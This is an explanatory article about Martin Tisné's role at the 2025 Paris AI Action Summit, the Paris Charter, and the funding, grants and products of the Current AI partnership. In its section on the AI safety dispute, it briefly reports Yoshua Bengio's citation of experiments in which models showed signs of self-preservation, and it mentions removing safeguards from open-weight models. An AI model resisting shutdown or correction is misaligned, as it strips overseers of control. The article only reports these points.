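# Martin Tisné, the Paris AI Action Summit and the Current AI partnership

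## Tisné's role at the Paris AI Action Summit

Martin Tisné is the chief executive of the AI Collaborative, a philanthropic organisation that works for democratic control of artificial intelligence (AI). He served as France's envoy for public interest AI at the AI Action Summit, an international meeting held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. There he launched Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies that funds public interest AI. Its founders announced $400 million at the launch and a target of $2.5 billion over five years.

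Public interest AI is AI built, funded or governed to serve the public, with open access and public accountability, where the market alone would not provide it. As envoy, Tisné prepared the French government's agenda on public interest AI. Kahn (2025) reported in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* that the organisation Tisné runs was among Current AI's funders. His biography at the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a French think tank, describes him as a founder of Current AI and the chair of its board.

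### From aid transparency to AI

Before he worked on AI, Tisné spent most of his career trying to get governments to publish what they know and what they spend. He co-founded Publish What You Fund, a campaign for transparency in foreign aid, and then directed the Transparency and Accountability Initiative, a group of large donors to open-government work. In that role he helped set up the Open Government Partnership in 2010 and 2011. Its more than 70 member governments now work with civil society groups on transparency and public participation. His Paris Peace Forum biography, *Martin Tisné*, credits him with founding the partnership alongside the Obama White House, but the partnership's own page, also titled *Martin Tisné*, says he "helped found" it and held a civil society seat on its steering committee from 2011 to 2016.

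He also initiated the International Open Data Charter and a similar charter for the G8 group of rich countries, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Martin Tisné*. Open data here means government data that anyone may reuse. It relates directly to his later work because AI developers need data to train their models.

Tisné was linked to Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, through Luminate, where he was a managing director in charge of data and digital rights. Luminate grew out of the governance programme of the Omidyar Network, one of Omidyar's philanthropies, according to Government Technology's *New Global Civic Tech Group Emerges from Omidyar Network*. In November 2023 Tisné became chief executive of the AI Collaborative, whose stated purpose is to help regulate AI on democratic principles and give the public a voice in that regulation.

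Omidyar's philanthropies funded Tisné's organisation, the AI Collaborative, but sources disagree about which of them it belongs to. Kahn places it within the Omidyar Network, while the Paris Peace Forum calls it an initiative of The Omidyar Group. According to InfluenceWatch's hostile profile, *AI Collaborative*, The Omidyar Group is the parent and the Omidyar Network supplied the first $30 million, which would explain both descriptions.

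### The summit and its envoys

The Paris meeting was the third in a series of summits that began with a focus on AI safety. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, on the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration on AI safety there. Britain and the United States also led the way in creating AI safety institutes, public bodies that evaluate models and research their risks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union pledged to create their own institutes (Torchio, *The Paris Summit*, 2025).

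France made the summit much larger than Britain's. Britain had capped attendance at 100 people from about 30 countries, while more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. France also chose India as co-chair. Indian officials sat on the steering committee and in all five working groups, and co-chaired the group on global governance.

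Each of the five working groups, or contact groups, had its own theme and thematic envoy. The French government set out the plans for the groups in its *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*.

| Theme | Thematic envoy | What the organisers planned |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Martin Tisné | A global platform for shared data, open models and citizen participation |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | A network of observatories to track AI's effects on work |
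| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Faster adoption of AI, with respect for copyright and the environment |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Open technical solutions and common standards for safety and security |
| Global governance of AI | Henri Verdier | Better coordination among existing international initiatives |

Anne Bouverot, a former telecommunications executive and President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, ranked above the thematic envoys. She ran the preparations as a whole and reported to an international steering committee with members from some 40 countries and international institutions. Kahn calls Tisné a "special envoy" too, but he was one of five thematic envoys, who each led one contact group. The committee gave the groups broad guidelines, and the groups worked out what the summit would announce. The envoys also travelled to collect proposals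 from governments, companies and foundations. More than 700 people took part in the contact groups, over 200 of them in Tisné's.

It is less clear who appointed Tisné. A paper circulated by the Council of the EU records that Macron appointed Bouverot, and describes the thematic envoys as supporting her. The press kit does not give the date of the envoys' appointment or name the person who chose them. Tisné's contact group began work in June 2024, so he had probably taken up the role by then. The organisers did not publish a reason for choosing him, but he and Bouverot already knew each other's work from the French government's commission on AI, where she was co-chair and he was a member.

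### What the public interest theme was for

The organisers justified Tisné's theme by citing three problems they expected AI's current course to cause. Inequality would grow between those who control AI and those who use it. Progress would stay in the hands of a few private companies, which would reduce the variety of developers and weaken the sovereignty of countries with no leverage over the technology. Societies would also miss chances to solve problems such as cancer, because public interest projects were fragmented and data were scarce.

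A new fund can pay for datasets and bring scattered projects together, but it has far less influence over who controls the leading models, which depends on chips, capital and competition law as well as on data. Tisné's statement in the press kit was still about control. He wrote that AI models can affect whether women find work or researchers find treatments, and that "society must remain in control" because these are collective choices.

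The remedy was to be a global platform that would help new projects get started. It would offer data, open models and methods of citizen participation that any state or organisation could reuse, with open access to some resources and controlled access to others. Bouverot's favourite example of what public data can do was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Its developers trained it on a public database that biologists had been filling for decades. The Paris Peace Forum ran a call for existing projects and selected about 50 from around the world for display at the summit.

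A week before the summit, Bouverot told the foreign affairs committee of the French National Assembly that two concrete initiatives would come out of it, a foundation for public interest AI and a coalition for sustainable AI (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). Tisné's theme therefore supplied one of the summit's two main announcements. It also fitted closely with French industrial policy. Bouverot told the committee that the summit had a clear economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI, and that they were betting on open source and their own talent to get there. She described a "third way", distinct from the American and Chinese ones, through smaller, open models for specific uses. France had a commercial interest in the kind of AI that Tisné was promoting as a public good. This helps to explain why the government gave it such prominence, though it does not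 make the case for it wrong.

### The Paris Charter

On 11 February ten countries endorsed *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025): Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. Neither the United States nor China is on the list.

The Charter's signatories did not settle on a single meaning of "public interest". They wrote that it differs between communities, countries and contexts, that it requires opportunities for public participation, and that it must serve equity and equality. Most of this concerns how people should decide what the public interest is rather than what they should conclude. Open Government Partnership's 2026 essay *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI* similarly calls for open conversations with civil society to define the term. This approach suits a document that Chile, India and Switzerland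 all had to accept, but it is less useful to a funder choosing between two applications, because almost any project with some public consultation could claim to qualify. The Charter's clearest limit is the signatories' recognition that nobody should develop or deploy AI in areas where it is incompatible with international human rights law.

The Charter's signatories argue that the main bottleneck for AI in the public interest is good, properly governed data, not computing power as many had assumed. Tisné told Kahn the same thing that week. The signatories favour smaller models, which need less data and energy and which developers can adapt to local needs. They also agree on principles of openness, accountability, participation and transparency. They say accountability relies on enforcing existing laws and frameworks, and on giving researchers, oversight bodies and civil society the means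 to do their work.

The ten countries supported the creation of a "global initiative" for AI in the public interest and promised to identify their contributions and agree on shared objectives by 30 June 2025. The Charter does not specify any sums of money or means of enforcement.

The Charter does not name Current AI, but the two are clearly connected. The French presidency published the Charter and the announcement of Current AI on the same day, as the links in SCAI's *Brief of Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* show. The MacArthur Foundation, one of Current AI's founding partners, lists the partnership's aims as data, openness and accountability, all of which are central to the Charter. The Charter is best read as a political endorsement of the kind of body Tisné was launching, though it did not oblige any signatory to fund that body.

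### The Platform and Incubator

In the summit's main text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the leaders welcomed a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator. Its founding members had launched it to support existing public and private initiatives, reduce the fragmentation between them and address digital divides. The organisers had cited fragmentation as one reason for Tisné's theme, and had called their planned remedy a "platform" and "incubator". Current AI opened on the day the leaders issued their statement, so the Platform and Incubator is most likely Current AI under a generic name.

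Support for the statement was far wider than for the Charter. *Paris AI Summit*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird, counts 61 signatory countries, including Japan, Australia, Canada, India, China and every member of the European Union. CSIS gives the same total but includes regional blocs, and Torchio gives 60. The difference hardly matters for Current AI, because a government could sign the statement without joining the platform or paying anything towards it. China, for example, signed the statement but did not join the Charter.

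The United States and Britain refused to sign. According to Torchio, the American delegation objected to references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact and a role for the United Nations. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the initiative was not in Britain's interest. None of the reported objections concerned the Platform and Incubator.

### The dispute over AI safety

The harshest criticism of the Paris agenda came from people who thought it had pushed AI safety aside. Seven months before the summit, Pouget (2024) noted in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that France was giving frontier risks a lower priority to advance its own vision. Tech Policy Press reported that the change of name from "Safety Summit" to "Action Summit" further worried safety researchers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California,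 Berkeley, said that people in the field believed the organisers had downgraded safety.

They had some grounds for thinking so, since safety had been the whole purpose of the Bletchley Park meeting but was only part of one of the five themes in Paris. The agenda left out the possibility that an AI system could escape human control. Bouverot said there was no evidence of that risk. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, disagreed. He pointed to recent experiments in which models had shown signs of self-preservation, and argued that such severe potential harm called for precaution even without scientific consensus. Some practical work on security also took place outside the leaders' meeting, in a half-day crisis exercise that the organisers scheduled for 250 to 300 AI developers and cybersecurity experts in parallel with the plenary on 11 February.

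Safety was still on the programme. Poupard's theme covered cybersecurity, malicious use and a review of the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made, and the press kit presents safety as a precondition of public interest AI. The summit's outcome supports the critics more than its agenda does. The Bletchley Park and Seoul summits had both led to new safety institutes. Torchio writes that the Paris statement included no substantial commitments on safety, even though Bengio's finished report was available to the leaders who signed it.

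Tisné's theme is harder to blame for this. The summit could have promoted public datasets and small models without doing less on frontier risks, and the two agendas could have supported each other. For example, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested before the summit that countries receiving help through the new initiatives could commit to good safety practice in return, but the Charter has no such condition.

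Supporters of the Paris approach answered that openness can itself improve safety. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, had made this case on the eve of the Bletchley Park summit in an open letter whose signatories held that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Tisné told Kahn that smaller models are easier to deploy safely because developers can more readily check that they do not amplify bias or discriminate. Others questioned whether frontier risks should take priority at all. The Open Government Partnership essay criticises debates about AI safety for dwelling on unknown future dangers while present harms go unaddressed, citing examples such as Australia's Robodebt scandal and a Dutch system for detecting fraud.

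These replies are convincing on bias, error and secrecy, where outside researchers need access to find faults, but weaker on deliberate misuse. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, a malicious user can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot take the model back. The ten signatories of the Charter promised access to independent auditing tools but did not ask developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

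## Who funded Current AI at its launch, and on what terms

The ten governments that endorsed the Paris Charter promised no money, so Tisné had to find it elsewhere. Macron launched Current AI on 11 February 2025, the summit's second day. Current AI's launch press release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), described the partnership's funding as a $400 million investment from the French government, the AI Collaborative and other governments, foundations and companies. In the version it sent to newswires, Current AI added that it aimed to raise a total of $2.5 billion over the next five years.

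The $400 million raised at launch was 16% of the $2.5 billion target. To raise the remaining $2.1 billion over five years, Current AI would have to bring in an average of $420 million a year until 2030, slightly more than its launch total.

Funders promise money to Current AI, which makes grants to projects that serve the public interest, but it is less clear who promised how much.

### The four classes of backer

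Current AI listed its backers in four groups. It did not publish an amount for any of them at the launch.

| Class | Members | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Core partners (7) | French government, AI Collaborative, Ford Foundation, MacArthur Foundation, Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Google, Salesforce | Promised money |
| Country partners (9) | France, Chile, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia, Switzerland | Gave political support; only France was also a core partner |
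| Supporters (5) | Hugging Face, Instacart, Norrsken Foundation, Pleias, Sakana AI | Backed the launch publicly; any money is unclear |
| Champions (11) | Technology executives and investors, including Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI | Signed an open letter |

Current AI named most of its core partners as funders in its press release, and Kahn counts the Ford Foundation among the main philanthropic funders. The MacArthur Foundation announced that it was a founding partner but did not state its own contribution.

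The country partners' contribution is less clear. A news report from the eve of the summit, *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* (2025), lists Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria among the governments that would supply the $400 million. Current AI itself said only that these governments had "committed to supporting the partnership", which could mean money or just goodwill. Some may have paid, but their place on the list is not evidence that they did.

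Accounts differ on the number of governments involved. Current AI gave eight in one version of its press release and ten in the other, while Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* gives nine and then lists ten. The nine country partners are France and eight others. The ten are the signatories of the Paris Charter, including India, which is not on Current AI's list of country partners. The French foreign ministry later wrote that the ten had signed a charter pledging to support Current AI (Ministère de l’Europe et des Affaires étrangères, *L’intelligence artificielle*, 2025). The Charter mentions only a "global initiative", which the ministry evidently took to be Current AI.

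Kahn inferred from the label "supporters" that those five organisations had promised less than the core partners, but they may have promised nothing. Each of the five had a founder or senior executive among the eleven champions, so the two lists largely repeat the same endorsements. Pigment (2025), a business software firm whose co-chief executive was a champion and signed the letter, similarly announced that it had "pledged support" and did not mention a contribution of its own.

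### France's share

The best figure for France's contribution is €100 million, from The Next Web's 2026 news report *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. It is also reported as $100 million, which is only slightly different. Euronews (2025) converted the $400 million total to €387 million at the time of the launch, a rate that makes €100 million about $103 million. France would then have supplied roughly a quarter of the total, and other funders nearly $300 million.

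French officials have been less specific. Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, told the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee in March 2025 that Current AI was a mixed public and private foundation with an initial €400 million (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2025). The foreign ministry used the same figure two months later. Both seem to have replaced dollars with euros without converting the amount, and neither gave France's share. The national audit court listed Current AI among the summit's results without giving a sum (Cour des comptes, *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025). The €100 million figure is therefore based on press reporting rather than a budget document.

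If the figure is right, the commitment was large by French standards. The audit court put the state's planned spending on its national AI strategy from 2023 to 2025 at €1.1 billion, about eleven times as much.

### Endowment, investment or commitments

Kahn called the $400 million an "endowment", Current AI called it an "investment", and The Next Web referred to "commitments". These words describe different arrangements.

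A foundation with an endowment normally keeps the capital and spends the income from it. If Current AI held $400 million and spent 5% a year, it could give out about $20 million annually for as long as the capital lasted. If it spent everything within five years, it could give out $80 million annually. The backers do not expect to get their money back with a profit, according to Ayah Bdeir, Current AI's chief executive, who said, "They're not investors, they're funders."

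"Commitments" is the safest word, because it covers money that funders have promised but may not have paid. Funders can pay a commitment in instalments, attach conditions to it or reduce it. France's audit court found that, for the country's own AI strategy, the state had planned a third less spending for 2023 to 2025 than it first announced, and that only 35% of the planned money had been used by the end of June 2025. This does not mean that France paid Current AI late, but it is a good reason not to treat the launch figure as money already received.

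### What the money was for

Current AI set out three funding areas at the launch.

The first was data, meaning wider access to valuable, locally relevant datasets in fields such as media, healthcare and education. Tisné's examples included data that could help researchers cure cancer. Governments often hold such data but have not made them easy to use. Tisné told Kahn that any access would have to be secure and protect privacy.

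The second was openness, which covered open standards and tools that others can use and adapt. Tisné said the foundation would pay for work on a "resilient open source AI ecosystem" and look to support smaller models for specific purposes. He thought the market could still move towards either a few companies with proprietary models or wide access through open ones.

The third area was accountability. Grants could pay for audits of models and datasets, for example, or for ways to involve the public in decisions about AI. Current AI also planned systems to measure AI's social and environmental effects.

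These areas are broad enough to include most non-commercial work on AI. The foreign ministry listed more concrete fields: multilingual AI, the protection of children from AI's risks, tools for AI safety, and controlled sharing of data in education, health and science.

The launch documents give much less detail about who would choose between such projects. The press release does not describe a board, the funders' voting rights or a procedure for selecting grantees. This matters partly because Tisné was at once France's envoy, the head of one core partner and the founder of the organisation that would receive the money. Holding all three roles probably made the fundraising possible, but it also made it more important to publish rules on who could approve a grant and who had to stand aside.

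Macron's stated aims were wider than Tisné's and more national. He said Current AI would give many partners access to data, infrastructure and computing power, and so help develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe". He also expected it to diversify the market and encourage innovation around the world. Pigment's co-chief executive, Eléonore Crespo, hoped the foundation would help Europe invest more strategically in technology.

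A later French programme suggests that this was more than launch-day rhetoric. AI Pioneers, which the state started in September 2025, funds breakthrough projects that matter for the economy and national sovereignty. According to the French entry in an international policy database, European partners in these projects may apply to the "Current AI Foundation" for money (OECD, *AI Pioneers*, 2026). The entry gives no example of such a grant. If Current AI makes these grants, some of its money could go to French industrial priorities rather than to needs that the market has neglected.

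### The objection to corporate funders

Current AI's founders wanted to prevent a few large companies from controlling AI, yet its core partners included Google and Salesforce, a large business software company. A funder can influence an organisation without giving orders, because staff may avoid projects that would upset a company whose next payment they need.

At an Assemblée nationale hearing a week before the summit, Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry analyst speaking in a personal capacity, told deputies that AI was strengthening the big technology companies, which already hold much of the data, chips, computing power and talent. Benoît Tabaka of Google France said Google had chosen not to release Gemini, its most powerful model, as open source, so that it could control how people used it. Google did release a separate model, Gemma, which it described as open source. The company can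 therefore support open AI in general and still have a strong interest in keeping its best models closed.

Two deputies raised related worries, though neither was talking about Current AI's funders. Pierre Pribetich, a Socialist, asked how open-source AI could stay open under financial pressure, and Dominique Voynet, of the Ecologist group, mentioned concern about technology giants' influence on European regulation. Tabaka answered Pribetich by talking about making it easier for customers to switch cloud providers, which does not help a grant-maker that depends on a technology company for income.

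Before the summit, Tisné told NDTV that the future of AI was "not private or public" but both. He said the state has a large role in sharing data and that open-source AI needs support from governments and companies. He also wanted patient organisations involved when projects use sensitive health data. He was speaking generally, not answering critics of Current AI's funding. His remarks are a good argument for working with companies, which have skills and tools that governments lack, but they do not show that companies should also fund the body meant to counterbalance them.

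Five of the seven core partners are foundations, philanthropic organisations or governments, which offers some protection, but how much depends on each funder's share. If Google supplied 2% of the money, Current AI could manage without it, but at 30% the threat of withdrawal would be serious. The launch press release includes no limit on corporate contributions and no policy on conflicts of interest. Publishing each funder's share would be the easiest way to answer the objection.

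### The objection about scale

The sum is also small compared with what large technology companies plan to spend on AI. Laetitia Saint-Paul, who chaired the Assemblée nationale hearing with Chappaz, pointed to Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to spend about $500 billion over four years on giant data centres. President Donald Trump had announced it shortly before the summit. The plan averages $125 billion a year, which is more than 300 times Current AI's $400 million in launch money and 50 times the whole $2.5 billion.

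At the Paris summit, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France, mostly for data centres. That was about 280 times what Current AI had raised.

Supporters could answer that Stargate and the French investments were mainly for data centres, and that a grant-maker needs far less money to improve a medical dataset or pay for an audit. Bdeir has also said that "scale is not always the measure". Mike Bracken, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, told Computer Weekly that there were already plenty of ethics committees and think tanks, but no public institution that created AI assets for the whole world. He thought it important that Current AI started with a budget.

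This answer works for Tisné's version of Current AI but much less well for Macron's. Tabaka told deputies that a company developing AI models had to raise tens or even hundreds of millions of euros, largely because of the cost of computing power. At the upper end of that range, $400 million would pay for only a few models. If the foundation provided computing power to "a large number of partners", as Macron promised, it would quickly run out of money unless others supplied the machines.

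Tisné described Current AI to Computer Weekly as a financial vehicle that would provide "a North Star for public financing", so its grants were meant to guide much larger public budgets rather than pay for everything. On that view, the launch total matters less than whether governments follow with their own money, and at the launch only France had clearly done so.

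## What Current AI has spent and built since the launch

Current AI had no permanent chief executive when Macron launched it, and it spent most of its first year getting organised. It announced an interim committee on 13 May 2025, three months after the summit. At a national AI conference in Rabat in early July, it said it was deepening its partnership with Morocco. Two weeks later it advertised for an "initial CEO".

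Ayah Bdeir took the job in January 2026, nearly a year after the launch. According to her *Biography*, she had led AI strategy at Mozilla and advised its president and board on how to reinvent the organisation. Before that she founded littleBits, which made educational electronics kits, and by her own account she spent 15 years in open-source hardware. That background helps explain why Current AI's first product under her was a device.

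Tisné became chair of Current AI. Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026), a record of a session at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi on 20 February 2026, lists him as both chair and head of the AI Collaborative. The overlap between funder and recipient at the launch had therefore continued.

Current AI's legal form is harder to establish. Bdeir calls it a public-private partnership, The Next Web calls it a nonprofit, and French officials have called it a foundation. All three could be right, since a partnership can operate through a nonprofit company or a foundation. The legal form determines what the organisation has to disclose. An American charity, for example, must publish a yearly tax return showing its income and spending, while a partnership with no legal identity of its own might appear only in its host's accounts.

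### From funder to builder

At the launch, Current AI looked mainly like a grant-maker. Under Bdeir it also builds products. In Delhi, she described grants as one "pillar" of the work. The other is to find a gap in technology that a partner also cares about, build something together to fill it and release the result as a public good. Her long-term aim is a complete public AI stack, made up of infrastructure (such as chips and cloud services), data, models and applications.

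Bdeir calls this a "public option" for AI. In American health policy, a public option is a government insurance plan that people can choose instead of a private one. According to The Next Web, she told TechCrunch that a technology that will change every part of people's lives needs a public alternative like the World Wide Web, "available to anyone, for free."

The comparison works better for software than for running costs. CERN, the physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee invented the Web, gave up its rights to the code in 1993, and anyone could then run a website on their own computer. People can copy an open model just as freely, but every chatbot answer uses computing power that someone has to pay for. Of Current AI's first two products, the handheld device Suno Sutra runs the models on its own hardware, while the chatbot Alpha Chat depends on computing power from a partner.

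Bdeir also told the Delhi audience that an alternative to the dominant AI companies has little chance unless it matches the scale of their finances and ambition. This is hard to reconcile with her later remark that scale is not always the measure, unless she expects partners to supply most of the scale, as they have for Current AI so far.

### Suno Sutra

Suno Sutra is a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Current AI made it with Bhashini, the Indian government's language AI programme, and Kalpa Impact coordinated the work. They presented it at the Delhi session. *Making AI for everyone* (2026), Current AI's invitation to the session, described it as the organisation's "debut collaborative build". Talks with Bhashini had begun before Bdeir arrived, but the team built the prototype in five or six weeks.

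Bhashini supplied the language models, and Current AI's engineers, led by Andrew Tergis, worked on the device and its software. The main demonstration was an application for people with impaired vision. The user takes a photograph, presses a button and asks a question aloud. One model turns the speech into text and a second translates the text into English. A large language model then answers the question using the photograph. The second model translates the answer back into the user's language, and a final model reads it aloud.

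All of this runs on the device, so the user's voice and pictures don't have to go to a company's servers. To fit the models into so little memory, Bhashini's engineers quantised them, which means storing the numbers inside each model less precisely. This usually makes a model less accurate. Shalindra Pal Singh of Bhashini said his team had avoided any loss of accuracy, but he gave no test results.

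The device's reliance on English is a more basic limitation. Speech recognition errors can carry over into the translation and then the answer. Bdeir and Tisné object to AI that reflects only a few dominant cultures, but the language model works in English, so the device could answer in fluent Hindi and still miss local knowledge. Abhishek Singh, who organised the Delhi summit, illustrated this problem with a scene from a film about women in the Indian state of Jharkhand who label images for an American company. One of them marks a worm as "not a pest" because she knows it eats only dying leaves, and her manager rebukes her.

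Bdeir argues that Current AI should make hardware because dependence starts there. Large technology companies are selling AI glasses, speakers and robots, and start-ups that build on these products come to rely on a device they do not control. She compared this with the way the iPhone tied developers to Apple. Current AI has released Suno Sutra as open source, but the prototype runs on a Jetson board from the American chip company NVIDIA. Tergis said that the software did not depend on that board. If so, Current AI has avoided locking developers into one supplier, though it has not yet produced an open alternative to the chip.

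The public evidence of the device's quality is a short stage demonstration, in which it named three brands of chocolate bar on a table and answered questions in Hindi. There are no published field trials, sales figures or user numbers. Bhashini's chief executive, Amitabh Nag, said that his systems handled about 15 million inferences, or runs of a model, each day on 200 graphics processors. That is good evidence that people use Bhashini's online service, but the figure does not cover Suno Sutra.

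The device's makers mostly present it as a starting point. CitizenNest, in *Digital Services*, describes it as a "reference device", a working design that others can adapt. Bhashini put up $110,000 for a challenge inviting developers to build on it. Bdeir suggested a crop adviser for farmers or a toy that does not send a child's data to the cloud. She also wanted later versions to be cheaper and smaller, with longer battery life. These were ideas for others to take up, not things Current AI has already delivered.

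### The first grants

Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, 16 months after the launch. It gave $3.2 million to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The Next Web did not name the organisations or report how much each received.

The money is for datasets in more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous people's data inside their Amazon territory, and tools for auditing AI systems. These purposes fit the launch plan closely, since data and accountability were two of its three funding areas. They also meet the definition of public interest AI better than a general chatbot does, because a company has little commercial reason to build a dataset for a language with few speakers and even less to pay for an audit of its own product.

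Bdeir objects to commercial work on small languages partly over consent. She said companies build multilingual models to expand their markets, whether or not the speakers have agreed. For some Indigenous languages, the training data include Bible translations by missionaries, which developers used before the communities had agreed.

Consent checkpoints are one way to prevent this. A project pauses at agreed stages, such as before recording speech, training a model on the recordings or releasing that model, and continues only if the community agrees again. People who were happy to make an archive can therefore still refuse to let it become training data. Asking before each stage matters because consent is hard to withdraw later. Developers cannot easily remove one group's recordings from a trained model or recall copies that others have downloaded. Keeping the data on local machines makes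 a refusal easier to enforce, because outsiders have no copy to use.

This kind of control conflicts to some extent with Current AI's commitment to openness. If a community can stop a release, some of the resulting data and tools may never be open to everyone. Tisné raised the issue in Delhi when he spoke of Indigenous communities that regard cultural data as part of their heritage. Bdeir admits that none of the grantees has fully resolved who owns the data, and she sees making them face that question as part of the grants' purpose.

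### Alpha Chat

In July 2026 Current AI launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot, in Geneva. Ten organisations assembled it in seven weeks, including Mozilla, the MIT Media Lab and Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. Together they contributed the model, safety tools and computing power. Hugging Face was one of the five "supporters" at Current AI's launch whose contribution was unclear. Its work on Alpha Chat is a concrete contribution, though not a financial one.

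The model is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, Current AI chose it after an independent evaluation of open-weight models based on the origin of their training data, openness, governance and ability in many languages. Apertus suited those criteria because its developers have published the training data and code as well as the weights, and trained it on more than 1,000 languages.

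EPFL does not list general ability among its criteria. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* describes the model as competitive with the best open models of the same size, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. That is a respectable result, but most people will compare Alpha Chat with the leading commercial chatbots, and this result does not show how it would do against them.

Alpha Chat differs from those products most clearly in its design. It does not present itself as a person or encourage people to talk for as long as possible. It also gives users more control by letting them see how much time and energy they have used, delete all their data with one click, and see each tool at work during a conversation. Current AI and its project partners run the service. EPFL has said that it does not operate the chatbot or manage users' data.

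Alpha Chat, which EPFL calls experimental, is the first milestone in AI Potluck, a 12-month project to build an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source components. By the end of October 2026, the project had introduced a second version in AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours*, under the slogan "Your language. Your data. Your rules." Neither the project nor its partners have released user numbers or test scores for Alpha Chat.

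Current AI has also made an agreement with Sakana AI, a Japanese company that was another of its launch "supporters". They plan to build a shared open stack for Japanese and for communities in the Global South that large models serve poorly. The Next Web reported the deal in July 2026 but gave no budget or delivery date.

### How much of the money has gone out

By July 2026, about 17 months after the launch, Current AI had awarded grants worth 0.8% of the $400 million its funders had committed. It could have paid out less than that if it pays the grants in instalments.

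That is slow whether the launch figure is treated as a five-year budget or as an endowment. Spending it evenly over five years would have paid out about $113 million by then, and an endowment spending 5% a year would have paid out about $28 million. The late appointment of a chief executive explains much of the gap, since Bdeir had been in the job for only about five months when the grants went out.

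The 0.8% also excludes what Current AI spent on its own staff and products, which could be a large part of its spending now that it has moved towards building things itself. The ratio also doesn't show how much of the $400 million Current AI had received. An organisation that has awarded $3.2 million is in a very different position if it has received $20 million than if it has received $400 million.

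The total committed to Current AI seems to have grown little. Current AI said it had "over $400 million" in backing in July 2025, and The Next Web reported much the same figure a year later. Current AI would have needed to raise roughly another $600 million in its first 17 months to stay on course for $2.5 billion in five years.

For comparison, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, pledged $500 million over five years in October 2025. Its members include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, which are also core partners of Current AI. In May 2026 it announced "more than $18 million in new grants", but about half of that money had no recipients yet. Griffin (2026), in *Humanity AI's First $18M*, counts twelve grants of $500,000 each, one of $3 million and $10 million set aside for a later open call. These add up to $19 million, slightly more than Griffin's total of $18.1 million,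 so at least one of the figures is probably approximate.

| | Current AI | Humanity AI |
|---|---|---|
| Committed at launch | $400 million | $500 million |
| Time from launch to first grants | 16 months | 7 months |
| Awarded to named or identified projects | $3.2 million (0.8%) | $9 million (1.8%) |
| Set aside for later grants | No figure reported | $10 million (2%) |

Humanity AI therefore awarded nearly three times as much in less than half the time, but its task was easier. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for TechEquity, a group that campaigns to hold the technology industry to account. The $3 million grant will fund public discussions about AI, beginning in American libraries. Other recipients, listed in the Mellon Foundation's copy of the announcement, work on journalism and higher education. Foundations can fund established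 organisations like these quickly, and Griffin saw no sign of a competition for the first twelve grants. Current AI had to set up an organisation first, and it should not rush a project that needs a community's consent at several stages to improve a spending ratio.

A low ratio after 17 months is therefore weak evidence that Current AI will fail, but it makes the original timetable look difficult. To pay out the rest of the $400 million by February 2030, Current AI would have to award about $9 million a month, nearly three times the total of its first round.

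## Tisné's case for open and accountable AI

Since 2018, Tisné has published the arguments behind Current AI's grants for community-controlled datasets and audit tools and its choice of a fully open model for Alpha Chat. He began with accountability, arguing that people need protection as groups, not only as individuals, from organisations that use data to make decisions about them. On openness, he thinks countries outside the United States and China should share open AI instead of each trying to build their own.

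### Why individual consent fails

In 2018, a popular proposal for countering the power of technology companies was to give people ownership of their personal data. Koenig (2018) argued that the digital revolution must lead to a right to own personal data, just as the printing press had led to intellectual property. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Tim Cook of Apple also said that data belonged to users.

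Tisné rejected this idea in *It's time for a Bill of Data Rights*, an essay for MIT Technology Review. He wrote that one person's data are of little use to an insurer, which combines them with data from thousands of others to sort people into groups, such as "heavy smoker with a drink habit". If the insurer's algorithm puts someone in the wrong group, owning their data won't correct the mistake. Keeping the data secret may not help either, because the insurer can still draw conclusions from what it knows about similar people.

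Tisné proposed rights against unreasonable surveillance, hidden manipulation and unfair discrimination based on data. Boing Boing (2018) added a practical objection to data ownership, which was that a few giant companies could make people sign their property away in the terms of service. According to *Beyond Data Ownership*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, property in data would rely even more heavily on consent and so magnify the flaws of consent. In *Privacy’s Rights Trap*, Waldman (2022) extended the criticism to individual rights to see, correct or delete data, which he said leave social harms untouched.

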